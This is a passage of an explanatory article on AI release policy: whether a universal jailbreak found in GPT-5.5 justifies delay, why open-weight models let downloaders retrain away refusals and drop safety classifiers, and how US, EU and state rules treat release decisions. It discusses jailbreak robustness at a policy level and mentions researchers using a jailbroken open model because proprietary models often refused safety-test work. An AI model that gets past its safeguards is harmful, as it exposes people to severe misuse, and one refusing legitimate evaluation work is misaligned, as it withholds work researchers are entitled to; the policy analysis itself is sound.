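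This makes the standard easy to apply equally to every company. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed it. Failing is a good reason to hold a model back, but version 1.0 covers only fixed attacks, so passing isn't enough to justify a release.

GPT-5.5 showed no such weakness when FAR.AI tested it about two months after the release, though the launch version might have done worse.

| Standard | Verdict on GPT-5.5 | What could change the verdict |
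|---|---|---|
| No known universal jailbreak | Wait for a retest | Proof that the launch version blocks UK AISI's method |
| Cost of a jailbreak exceeds the harm | Probably hold back | Evidence that the jailbreak hardly raises the chance of severe harm |
| Little added risk | Depends on the comparison | Agreement on which models attackers can already use |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | No objection | A failure on the launch version |

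A short delay followed by a retest has the strongest case. It would have addressed the specific doubt about GPT-5.5 without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of a disaster. A delay until experts could find no universal jailbreak would be much harder to justify, because it might never end and attackers could use other models in the meantime.

### Why is an open-weight release different?

When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies that people download. Google DeepMind warns that a release may also let people remove any of the model's safeguards. They can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the classifiers.

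Once the weights are public, the developer loses most of the options it has with a hosted model. It can't block a wider range of requests, reroute risky ones or restrict the model to vetted users. It can still test the model and publish an improved version, but attackers can go on using the old one.

A low attack success rate is also much less reassuring for an open-weight model, since an attacker may not need a jailbreak. It is more useful to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. A cautious developer would assume that everyone has a universal jailbreak that preserves all of the model's abilities, and ask whether the release would still be acceptable. If it wouldn't, the developer could offer the model only through its own service and reconsider releasing the weights once similar abilities were widely available.

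Open weights have benefits, including for safety research. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests in their test, and used open-weight models to rate them because proprietary models often refused. Google DeepMind's framework allows an open release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

An open release also affects later decisions by other companies. If a model is judged by how much risk it adds, a powerful open-weight model permanently raises the baseline and makes it easier for every other developer to argue that its own model adds little risk. A mistake with open weights is therefore harder to correct than one with a hosted model.

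### What do governments require?

A US executive order from June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline that month, showing that it could stop a company from offering a model. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

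In October 2026, the legal publication Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The description fits if companies believe the government will punish them for releasing a model without its approval. The opposing argument is that no law requires a licence for every release and the government has acted only in particular cases. Either way, developers have no published rule on which jailbreaks would lead officials to intervene.

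The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories promise to make their safeguards robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking, and to release a model only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable. The code doesn't specify how many hours of expert attack the safeguards must survive.

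GovAI says developers' own frameworks have served as a foundation for the AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Turning voluntary promises into legal duties makes them harder to abandon. But if a developer promises only to reduce risk "sufficiently", a law enforcing that promise still leaves open whether a six-hour universal jailbreak should stop a release.
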